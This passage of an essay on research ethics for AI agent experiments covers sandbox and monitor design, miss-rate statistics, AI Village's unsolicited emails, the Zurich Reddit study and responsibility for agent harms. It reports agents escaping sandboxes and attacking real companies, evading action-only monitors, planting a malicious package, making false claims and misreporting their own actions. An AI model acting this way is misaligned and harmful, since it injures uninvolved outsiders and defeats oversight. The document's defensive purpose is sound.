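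In August Anthropic did not rule out tests that require the internet. It said it would work with outside evaluators to determine whether they could "reliably detect and halt" runs in which an unreleased model acted outside its scope. UK AISI's changes also control internet access rather than ban it. But no one can apply Anthropic's condition until "reliably" has a numerical threshold.

One way to get a number is to plant violations and count how many the monitor misses. If it catches all n of them, the upper end of the standard 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is approximately

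3 / n

If a monitor catches all 30 planted violations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. At UK AISI's failure rate of 10 in 122, 500 live runs would include about 41 bad ones, and a monitor with a 10% miss rate would overlook about four of them. If the monitor instead catches all of 300 planted violations, the upper limit on its miss rate falls to 1%, and at that rate it would be expected to overlook less than one bad run.

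The UK rate is probably higher than a well-designed test would produce, because those agents were not told to leave outsiders alone. But the miss rate could be higher than estimated if planted violations are easier to spot than real ones.

Researchers can also test a monitor on past failures. In July, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases of model misbehavior. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed case was an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' machines. That may well be minor inside a company, but the same attempt on a stranger's computer would be much harder to excuse.

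Monitors may become less reliable as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also evaded a monitor more often if the monitor could see only their actions. A laboratory that qualified for live access with one model should therefore retest its monitor with the next model.

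On balance, the case for live access is strong only for a narrow set of tests. The team should be able to say what it would learn online that it could not learn from a copy of the relevant tools or websites. It should open only the connections it needs, use a monitor that can block actions before they run, and keep the number of runs small. A general wish for more realism should not count as a reason, because it would justify almost any live test.

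### A protocol for one experiment

Suppose a university team wants to know whether an agent will stay within its scope when the easiest way to reach its goal is through someone else's computer. The team simulates a dental practice whose booking system contains one fake patient record. It also simulates a less secure supplier connected to the practice. The agent must retrieve the record without touching the supplier, and the team plans 500 runs. Because both the practice and the supplier are simulated, the experiment does not need the internet.

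| Step | What the team does | Failure it would probably have caught or limited |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Explains why an offline test can answer the question; checks that no real business has the invented names | Opus 4.7's attack on a real company with the same name as its target |
| 2. Safety case | Lists every way the agent could reach an outsider, with two separate barriers for each | Anthropic's reliance on a single layer of defence |
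| 3. Closed network | Copies the necessary tools into the sandbox; tries to reach the internet from inside before each batch of runs | The environments that Irregular and Anthropic left online |
| 4. Escape test | Has the model attack the sandbox, offline and under supervision | The unknown flaw that OpenAI's models used in July |
| 5. Trial solution | Has a person complete the task; checks that the agent can quit and that the target stays available | The early Opus 4.6 that could not quit; the research model whose target shut down |
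| 6. Scope | Names the practice as the only target and forbids everything else; repeats this during long runs | The UK agents that had no instruction to leave outsiders alone |
| 7. Monitor | Plants violations to measure the miss rate; blocks forbidden actions before they run | Mythos 5's malicious package and fake identities |
| 8. Stop drill | Has the person on call stop a practice run, and times it | The two and a half hours it took to stop OpenAI's job in September |
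| 9. Pilot | Does ten runs and reads every transcript before starting the rest | Repeated attacks on the same company |
| 10. Shutdown | Ends every process, cancels the agent's credentials and searches all the transcripts | The January incident that Anthropic found only in August |

The Australian guidance supports several of these steps. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and access, giving the agent credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

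A team could complete steps 1 and 5 in an afternoon with few resources. Steps 4 and 7 are harder for a university because they take a lot of computing time and require someone who knows how sandboxes fail. A small team could borrow a sandbox that specialists have already tested by attacking it, but the team would still have to check its own configuration.

The pilot can reveal only common failures. If one run in ten fails, the ten-run pilot has a 65% chance of including at least one failure. It would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, so the monitor has to stay on for all 500 runs.

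In this experiment, an attack on the simulated supplier is a result that the team can record before continuing. If the agent tries to leave the sandbox, the team should stop every run until it understands the cause, because other runs in the same environment may well fail in the same way. In July, Anthropic similarly halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet.

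## What is owed to people who never agreed to take part?

A closed network protects outsiders when an experiment does not need to involve them. But some researchers want to see how agents deal with real people, so they give the agents email or social media accounts and let them write to strangers.

### Unsolicited email from AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Its agents have their own computers and email accounts, share a chat, and get a new goal every week or so. That autumn, several of the agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists to promote a benefits eligibility tool and a puzzle game.

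Tekofsky explains in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the emails also contained falsehoods. For example, one agent told other charities that Heifer International was deploying the benefits tool globally, when Heifer had turned it down.

On December 22 the organisers told the agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. The agents mostly sent thank-you notes to programmers, scientists and teachers. On Christmas Day one of them thanked Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, for his work. Pike posted a furious response, much of it about the AI industry in general. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an AI-written summary on the project's own site, describes two more complaints. Guido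 van Rossum, who created the Python language, wrote "Stop", and the programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness.

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed how the email to Pike came about. The organisers' account of the autumn emails had focused on the agents' false statements. Willison thought agents would obviously make mistakes, and that the real problem was that the organisers had let them write to strangers without anyone checking the messages first. He argued that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

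Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, replied that the organisers wanted to know how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, which they can't do without contacting people. He also called it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals, as Hawking reported in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but accepted that the organisers should probably have acted after the autumn emails.

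The organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and later built an approval system. As Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*, before an agent can message a stranger, it must now submit the recipient and text to staff, who approve the message only if it should provide "substantial value" to that person. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt.

Binksmith was probably right about the time. If 200 people each spent two minutes on an email, they would spend under seven hours in total. But a person who writes a thank-you letter also gives up time, which is part of what makes the letter worth receiving and limits how many they send, a limit that an agent doesn't have.

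Agents also tend to choose the same people. Within a few days, these agents had written to Pike, van Rossum, the Linux creator Linus Torvalds and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. If a thousand teams ran this experiment, a few famous people might receive a thousand emails each. The Belmont Report's principle of justice covers who bears the burdens of research, and here the agents chose those people for their fame.

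### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Recipients of the AI Village emails were at least told that an AI system had written them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView without disclosing that AI had written them. In this forum of nearly four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds.

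The team wanted to measure how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. Many earlier studies had used paid participants who knew researchers were watching them. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that the team commented on 1,061 posts, each randomly assigned to one of three conditions.

| Who wrote the comment | What the writer had to work with | Comments that won a delta |
|---|---|---|
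| AI, generic | The post | 17% |
| AI, personalised | The post, plus another model's guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI, community-aligned | The post, plus training on comments that had won deltas | 9% |
| Human users | Whatever they knew | 3% |

The AI results come from only 478 observations because the team excluded deleted posts, so the rates may not hold for everyone who received a comment. Personalisation, the most intrusive part of the design, made no measurable difference, as the gap of about one percentage point was well within the margin of error.

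A researcher checked each comment for harm before it was posted. Even so, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The team also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

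The team wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. In the university's less favourable account, reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the team did not follow it. The forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments.

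Ho (2025) reported that the forum's moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers contacted them as "part of a disclosure step". According to an article in the AI Incident Database, more than a month of argument followed before the moderators told the users. The principal investigator received a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin.

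The university told the moderators that the study had produced important insights and that its risks were minimal. But Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that its importance justified breaking the forum's rules. They have a point about disclosure. One of their findings was that no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments, and they could not have learned this from users who already knew. But their argument does not justify inventing a rape victim, because the team could have hidden the use of AI while forbidding the models to claim any personal experience.

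The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method doesn't deceive anyone, though it cannot show how a real user would respond in the moment.

### Deliberately flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers tested whether the volunteers and professionals who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would notice harmful code in a small fix that looked useful. The researchers sent them patches under false identities, according to the Linux advisory board's report, which Machek (2021) quoted on the kernel mailing list.

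The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports that the researchers submitted four patches, one of which turned out to be valid, and that reviewers stopped them all. The researchers used no AI, but their design is close to what an agent did to an open-source maintainer in the UK test of July 2026.

The university's ethics review board (IRB) decided the project was not human research. The researchers had argued they were studying the process for accepting patches rather than anyone's behaviour, and that they had collected no personal information.

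They published their findings in February 2021. In April, the Linux developers received patches from a different Minnesota project. The university says their authors sent them in good faith, but the patches were poor, and the developers suspected another deception. The developers banned the entire university system from contributing, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Banned UMN Researchers Apologize to Linux Community*, and began re-examining its earlier contributions.

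In an open letter that It's FOSS reproduced, the researchers admitted that they should have found a way to consult the community and get permission. They later apologised for the "extra work" in a message that Cook (2021) answered for the Linux side. Reviewing four small patches takes little time. Most of the work was checking years of honest contributions, because the developers no longer knew which ones to trust.

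### Who counts as a human subject?

The Common Rule protects human subjects, whom it defines as living individuals about whom an investigator gathers and uses information. The rule does not bind a Swiss university and probably does not cover AI Village, but its definition is a useful test for all three cases.

| Person | Did an investigator interact with them? | Did the investigators use information about them? | Human subject? |
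|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user who received an AI comment | Yes, a researcher had checked the comment | Yes, at least whether they awarded a delta | Almost certainly |
| Reddit user whose post somebody later deleted | Yes | Perhaps not, since the team discarded these posts | Arguable |
| Reddit user who only read the comments | Barely | No | Probably not |
| Linux developer who reviewed a flawed patch | Yes, by email | Depends on whether the study was about reviewers or a process | Arguable; the board decided not |
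| Rob Pike | Only if the agent counts as the investigators' instrument | Only if they study his reaction | Probably not |

The Minnesota decision depends on the words "about whom". Someone who phones a shop to ask when it closes learns about the shop, not the assistant who answers. Likewise, the researchers could say they had learned about Linux. But the review process they were testing consisted of people reading code, and whether a reviewer spots a flaw is information about that reviewer's attention. The board's reading is possible, but it left the reviewers unprotected from a study designed to fool them.

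The board's decision was not unusual. Computer science experiments are generally seen as outside the remit of IRBs, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 survey of studies that used Reddit data. Only 13.9% of them mentioned an ethics board or something similar, although some of the others may have had approval without reporting it.

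The AI Village recipients are closer to being research subjects than they first appear, because the organisers measured success by the recipients' appreciation. If the organisers had systematically analysed the replies, the people who wrote them would have had a fairly good claim to protection. Someone who read the email, felt annoyed and deleted it would have lost the same amount of time and given the researchers nothing, but would have had almost no claim to protection.

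The definition also leaves out groups. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that users of r/ChangeMyView would stop trusting that they were arguing with people, and that the forum would then no longer serve its purpose. A forum is not a living individual, so a board that follows the definition closely may never consider this harm. If applied, *The Menlo Report*'s test of whether a study could harm people would cover every case in the table.

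### Deception, waived consent and debriefing

Even a recognised human subject does not always have to give consent. Under the Common Rule, a board can waive it if five conditions hold:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or a routine examination;
- researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use an anonymous version;
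- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare;
- where appropriate, the researchers tell the subjects more about the study afterwards.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code adds rules on deception. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's value justifies it and no honest alternative is feasible. They may never deceive people about something likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception to participants, which is called debriefing, as early as they can and no later than the end of data collection. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

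Deception is common in psychology, but it creates problems for other researchers. Collins points out in *The AI behind the curtain* that people who discover they were deceived in one experiment will be less trusting in the next. On a public forum, users may also become suspicious of one another.

The Zurich study would have had trouble meeting these rules. The team publicly posted a false account of rape without knowing which readers were survivors, which is hard to describe as minimal risk. Debriefing was also poor. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment, but users learned of it only because the moderators decided to tell them.

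### When the agent picks whom to contact

The Zurich researchers at least knew which posts they were commenting on. Review is harder if the agent chooses the people, because the board has to approve a study without knowing who will be in it. A thank-you note is harmless to most people, but an agent might send one to a child, or congratulate a widow on her late husband's career. Since an agent on the open internet could contact almost anyone, the board would have to judge the risk to the most vulnerable person the agent could plausibly find.

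Debriefing requires a complete list of the people the agent contacted. This is fairly easy with email, where the mail system should keep the list because agents often misreport their own actions. But if an agent posts on a public forum, the researchers cannot know who read the post, and the best they can do is publish a correction in the same place.

A debriefing message is another unsolicited email. Pike already knew that an AI system had written to him, so a second message explaining the first would probably have made things worse. Researchers should debrief everyone they have deceived and everyone whose information they keep. For anyone else, a working address for questions and complaints in the first message is enough.

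People may be unable to withdraw their data once researchers have shared it. AI Village's emails included a warning that the project publishes conversations by default, and it now offers researchers more than a year of its transcripts. Someone who sent an angry reply and later regretted it could ask the project to remove it, but copies might remain elsewhere.

These problems become much smaller if the researchers choose a pool of people and the agent can select only from that pool. Volunteers could agree that some of the messages they receive over the next month may come from an AI system, and that they will learn which ones at the end. Similarly, the Common Rule exempts some harmless behavioural studies from full review, but studies that involve deception qualify only if the participants have agreed beforehand that the researchers may mislead them.

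The study would be somewhat less realistic, since volunteers who expect an AI system may look for one. Spreading the messages over a month would reduce this effect but not remove it. A volunteer pool also cannot show whom an agent would contact if it could write to anyone. To find out, researchers can let the agent compose and address its messages as it likes, but send them all to a simulated inbox.

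Even people who volunteer for a study can agree only to what the researchers are able to describe. Someone who signed up to haggle over a bicycle has not agreed to be threatened by the agent. If the agent does something outside the description, the researchers should stop the run and tell the person what happened.

### Agents that run experiments on volunteers

Agents can already run studies of people in which every participant has consented. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents that took psychology studies from the first idea to a finished manuscript. The agents planned an experiment on memory and mental imagery, set it up on Prolific (a website where people sign up for paid research), and analysed the results.

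An Australian ethics committee had approved the study, and the experiment included an information page and a consent form. The agents could work only with tasks that the approval covered. Their software could have started recruitment of the 288 participants by itself, but the team had a person check the settings and launch it. Two experimenters watched for messages from participants throughout data collection, and the agents never saw anyone's identity.

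In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) went further and let the software recruit people itself. Their system designed a short experiment, put it online, found participants through Prolific, analysed their answers and designed the next one. It ran 18 experiments, with 359 participants in the nine on judgments of randomness and 1,659 in the nine on language. Stanford's IRB had approved the work. The agents had to follow strict templates, and the system automatically added the researchers' consent form to each experiment.

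Participants in these studies were recruited through Prolific, where they had chosen to take part in research. The researchers fixed the wording of the consent form and the range of tasks before recruitment began, so consent did not depend on the agents' judgment. For work this limited, those boundaries matter more than having a person launch each study, though that is a useful extra check. Templates can also contain mistakes. One that Prystawski and colleagues used failed to randomize the order of the questions. This did not harm the participants, but an error in the consent form would have affected everyone who signed it.

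Earlier in 2025, AI Village had shown what agents may do without such boundaries. The organisers told the agents to design and run an experiment on human subjects, and the agents planned one on how far people trust AI recommendations. According to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, staff stepped in because they feared the agents would falsely promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval. One agent wrote a survey with false promises of payment and an ethics review board but never sent it.

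The agents eventually recruited 39 people but left out the experimental condition, so the answers could not settle the question the agents had set out to study. These people had chosen to answer a survey, but their time was almost entirely wasted. A competent person checking the design before recruitment would probably have caught the mistake.

### Consent, disclosure, approval and payment

**Opt-in contact** protects people best, because they decide for themselves. After the complaints in December, AI Village's agents prototyped one version, a website where people could ask an agent for help. But volunteers differ from the general public. They probably like AI agents more than Pike does, so a study of volunteers would underestimate how much unsolicited contact annoys people.

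If a study cannot work with individual consent, researchers can ask someone who represents the community. The Minnesota team could have told a few senior Linux developers, who could have kept it from the reviewers and stopped any flawed patch that got through. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. Moderators cannot consent on behalf of four million people, but they can refuse a design that would damage the forum. Researchers who expect a refusal have a good reason to change the design, but they should still ask.

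Disclosing that the sender is an AI system prevents one kind of deception and takes almost no effort, but recipients still lose time, as Pike's reaction to a clearly labelled email shows. The label should name the person running the study. AI Village signed the email to Pike "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. Labels should also give the study's purpose and a way to stop the messages.

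Having a human approve each message addresses Willison's main objection and shifts some of the work from strangers to the researchers. AI Village has grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. If each agent proposed two messages an hour, staff would have to read 432 a day, which would take more than seven hours at a minute each. A team that finds this too much work can instruct its agents to propose fewer messages.

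How well approval protects people depends on the standard the approver applies. The Zurich team read every comment and still approved one falsely presented as coming from a rape victim, because they judged comments by their own understanding of harm. AI Village's requirement that a message have substantial value to the recipient is better, since it makes staff consider the recipient's point of view. It would have stopped the note to Pike. The remaining weakness is enforcement. Binksmith describes the requirement as something the organisers tell the agents, and Willison noted that an agent with a browser could open another email account.

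Compensation works well for volunteers. Wehr and colleagues paid their 288 participants about $4,500 in total, or roughly $16 each. It is impractical for a stranger who has lost two minutes reading an email, because the payment would be a few cents and arranging it would take longer than reading the email did. Compensation makes more sense when the burden is large. If an experiment forces a software project to spend days checking its code, the institution behind the experiment should offer to pay for that work and should set the money aside before the experiment starts. Offering payment afterwards does not replace asking first, because otherwise a team with enough money could impose on anyone it liked.

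## Who is responsible for what an agent does?

Someone harmed by an agent may want an explanation, an apology and compensation, and different people may owe each. "Responsible" can mean that a person caused the harm, is to blame for it, has to answer for it, or has to pay for it or repair it. Arguments about AI often go wrong by treating these meanings as the same.

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) gives the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but is too young to be blamed. The parent may be to blame for failing to keep watch.

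| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | The broken plate |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | An act or omission that contributed to the harm | The child, and a parent who looked away |
| Being to blame | A duty, enough knowledge and control to meet it, and no good excuse | The parent, if keeping watch was possible |
| Having to answer | A role that gives other people a claim to an explanation | The parent, even if blameless |
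| Having to pay or repair | A legal rule, a promise or a fair way to share the cost | The parent or an insurer |

Responsibility for paying compensation depends less on blame than other forms of responsibility do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that strict liability, for example, requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge and intention.

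In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) add a forward-looking kind of responsibility, which they call active responsibility. It includes the duty to prevent a system from harming people. They also say public bodies have a separate duty to explain their actions to citizens. UK AISI has this duty because it is part of the government. A company testing its own model does not, although it may still owe an explanation to the people its agent affected.

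Resnik and colleagues do not think the agent itself can be to blame. They argue that a moral agent must understand its duties and have its own motivation to meet them, and they see too little evidence that current AI systems do either, though they acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower bar. On Resnik and colleagues' view, retraining a badly behaved agent is a repair rather than a punishment, much as a mechanic fixes or replaces a car's failed fuel pump without blaming it. Even if an agent did deserve some blame, it has no money of its own, so a person or organisation would still have to pay.

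### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be responsible. The argument has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.
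2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer is responsible for defects, and the manual passes control to the operator by setting out how the machine will behave.
3. A learning machine changes as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it, because it works too fast, has better information than the operator, or runs where no expert is available.
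5. People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.

If all five are true, there will be more and more harmful actions that nobody controlled enough to be responsible for. In one of Matthias's examples, the elevators in an office tower learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer built them correctly, but the elevators had since changed their own settings.

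Many of today's agents do not fit premise 3 exactly, because the underlying model does not change during a run. Their behaviour is still hard to predict, since it depends on everything they read and do during that run. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that opacity and complexity can create a responsibility gap even if a system does not learn.

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Matthias himself points out that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can spread the cost through taxes and insurance.

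### Blame for taking the risk

Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking cannot predict whom they will hit, but they are to blame if they hit someone. Similarly, researchers who give a hacking agent an open internet connection cannot predict which company it will attack, but they can know that it might attack one. They controlled whether to take that risk, so they are to blame for taking it.

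Matthias anticipated part of this reply and allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. In another footnote, Matthias rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular one will. That is true, but a laboratory can know roughly what risk it is taking without a guarantee.

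Premise 5, that people cannot do without these machines, is also much weaker for experiments. People in a ninety-storey building need its elevators every day, but a laboratory can usually postpone a test or run it on a closed network.

If people are blamed for the risk they took, two laboratories that take the same poor precautions are equally to blame, even if only one laboratory's agent hurts anybody. This result is odd because only that laboratory has a victim to compensate, but it is easier to accept once the question of who is to blame is separated from the question of who should pay.

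Matthias's argument still holds for a laboratory that took every reasonable precaution and was unlucky. Nobody would be to blame, but the laboratory should still explain what happened and pay for the harm, because it chose to run the test and stood to gain from the results. The escape of OpenAI's models in July is not a clear example of bad luck. Nobody knew about the flaw the models used, but a company testing how well its models hack could have foreseen that they might find one in the sandbox.

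### Many hands and the nearest human

An agent experiment usually involves several organisations, and each may have an excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the same problem with a partly automated car. Those who contributed to a crash may include the driver, the carmaker, two software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and issue licences. This "problem of many hands" is older than AI and occurs in large bureaucracies and companies even without learning machines.

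Many people can be involved in what an agent does without leaving a gap in responsibility. If two engineers each skip a check that would have prevented an accident, each is fully to blame for skipping it, even though the other did too. Compensation, unlike blame, can be divided, so organisations that run a test together should agree beforehand who will pay for any harm.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, gaps in blame matter partly because people who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People may also look for a scapegoat.

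In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even with little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and its makers. She named the pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

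In an agent experiment, the person closest to the agent's actions might be a student who started the run or an employee who approves hundreds of the agent's messages a day. Before blaming that person for a problem, an investigator should find out whether they had enough time and information to notice it and the authority to stop the run.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is meant to prevent responsibility gaps rather than fill them after an accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used a theory of free will to develop their account of it for autonomous weapons, and extended the account to machines such as self-driving cars. They propose two necessary conditions for such control.

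The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies, for example, seemed to work but responded to the wrong facts. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

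An agent that leaves outsiders alone only because its network is closed has a similar weakness, since it may attack them as soon as someone opens the network. But a closed network can help meet the condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the surroundings as part of the design. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if it has its own lane.

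Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what the system can do and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

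The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap here, even though everyone means well and someone knows each relevant fact.

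They also discuss a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check before the flight that the system will let them do what they should. No pilot can inspect everything, so designers have a matching duty not to make such checks impossible or unreasonably difficult.

On this account, a person does not have to approve every action, but having a person present is not enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that people may be unable to supervise systems that work much faster and at a much larger scale than they can.

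An acknowledged limitation of the account is that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions. Meaningful human control makes it easier to identify who is responsible, but that person may still do something terrible. Researchers also have to decide whose reasons the system should track, an ethical question that the theory leaves open.

### A test that Anthropic ran with Irregular

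Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company the most serious of the first three incidents it reported. Anthropic had written the prompt, and Irregular had supplied the environment and chosen the fictional target's name, which the real company shared.

| Who | What they could foresee | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's author, at Anthropic | An agent that cannot find the flag will look elsewhere | The wording, including which systems were off limits |
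| The environment's builder, Irregular | An invented company name may belong to a real company | The name, the environment's design and its own checks |
| The laboratory's managers, at Anthropic | With many environments, somebody will eventually misconfigure one | Staff time for checks, live monitoring and the arrangement with Irregular |
| The model's trainers, at Anthropic | A model trained to finish hard tasks may continue when it should stop | The model's general habits, but not what it did in a particular run |

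Each of them could have foreseen that a hacking agent might enter a stranger's computer if the sandbox failed, though none could have predicted an attack on this particular company. If control required predicting the exact victim, nobody would be to blame. In 2012, *The Menlo Report* discussed the similar risk of malicious software escaping from a private machine.

Two of the mistakes, the choice of name and the lack of a stated scope, would have been easy to prevent. The managers probably deserve the most blame, because they decided how much checking to do. Anthropic says both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't start looking until July 23. It had found all three by the next day, so the evidence was not hard to find.

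The trainers had less control over these runs, but the set-up was not the only cause of the model's behaviour. In all four runs the model eventually identified the system as real, and this never led it to stop.

The test failed the tracking condition, because evidence that the company was real did not change what the agent did. It probably failed the tracing condition too, because neither company knew that the machines were online, so nobody understood what the agent could reach. Each company's share of the blame depends partly on what it had promised the other about the network. Anthropic says only that there was a "misunderstanding" about this.

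### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed to the incidents, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It connected this to blameless postmortems, an engineering practice of investigating failures without punishing individuals, so that people report mistakes honestly.

The promise is about fixes, so it is an example of active responsibility, but it does not settle who was to blame or who should pay. It is also a little less generous than it sounds, because Anthropic filled three of the four roles in the table.

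Still, this is a good way to approach fixes. If two companies independently check the network before a test, and each misses an open connection one time in ten, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. If each company leaves the check to the other, nobody does it. Having one organisation take charge also makes things easier for the victims, since a company whose data an agent has taken should not have to work out which of two unfamiliar companies to contact. Anthropic said it was helping the two companies it had reached to repair the damage.

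This approach has two possible problems. First, a blameless investigation protects employees, but the outsiders never agreed to it and are entitled to ask whether somebody was negligent. Second, if a laboratory takes all the responsibility, its partner may have less reason to improve. There is little sign of that here, because Irregular began its own investigation. Ideally, each company would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

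### Dividing the duties

In a more typical project, a university team might test a developer's model in an outside vendor's sandbox. The parties could divide their duties as follows.

| Party | Before the test | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Sets the scope, tests the network from inside, and does not start if a check fails | Stops the runs, keeps the records and explains what happened |
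| Institution | Provides time, training and money for possible harm; gives the researcher authority to stop the test | Contacts the people affected and pays them |
| Vendor | Documents the sandbox so that customers can test its settings | Shares its logs and fixes the same fault for other customers |
| Developer | Tells testers about the model's known misbehaviour | Investigates the model's behaviour and retrains it if necessary |

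The vendor's first duty applies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's point about designers. A university cannot fairly take responsibility for a sandbox it cannot inspect. The developer's duty to share information matters for the same reason. A university team cannot be expected to discover on its own that a model ignores instructions late in a long run.

If the institution pays first, the victim has to claim from only one party. The institution can then recover the money from the vendor or developer if either was at fault. This also keeps a graduate student from taking the blame for a manager's decision.

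These duties are easier to enforce if there is a record of who made each decision. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and drew advice from them for software teams. They recommend recording who approved what, deciding in advance which choices an agent must refer to a person, and keeping agent-written changes small enough to review. They also ask whether approving a large change written by an agent counts as meaningful control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. That seems unlikely if the person approving the change has not understood it.

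### Authors who use agents to do research

Someone also has to be responsible for the results when an agent does the research itself. Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who gives an agent a project and hears back two weeks later. By then the agent has directed other agents and robots, hired a few people for jobs the robots could not do, analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it.

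Resnik and colleagues argue that an agent cannot be an author because it can neither take moral responsibility for the paper nor consent to its publication. The scientist may not have contributed enough to qualify either, which would leave the paper with no eligible authors. To avoid this, they say people should contribute more from the start. If it is too late for that, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment.

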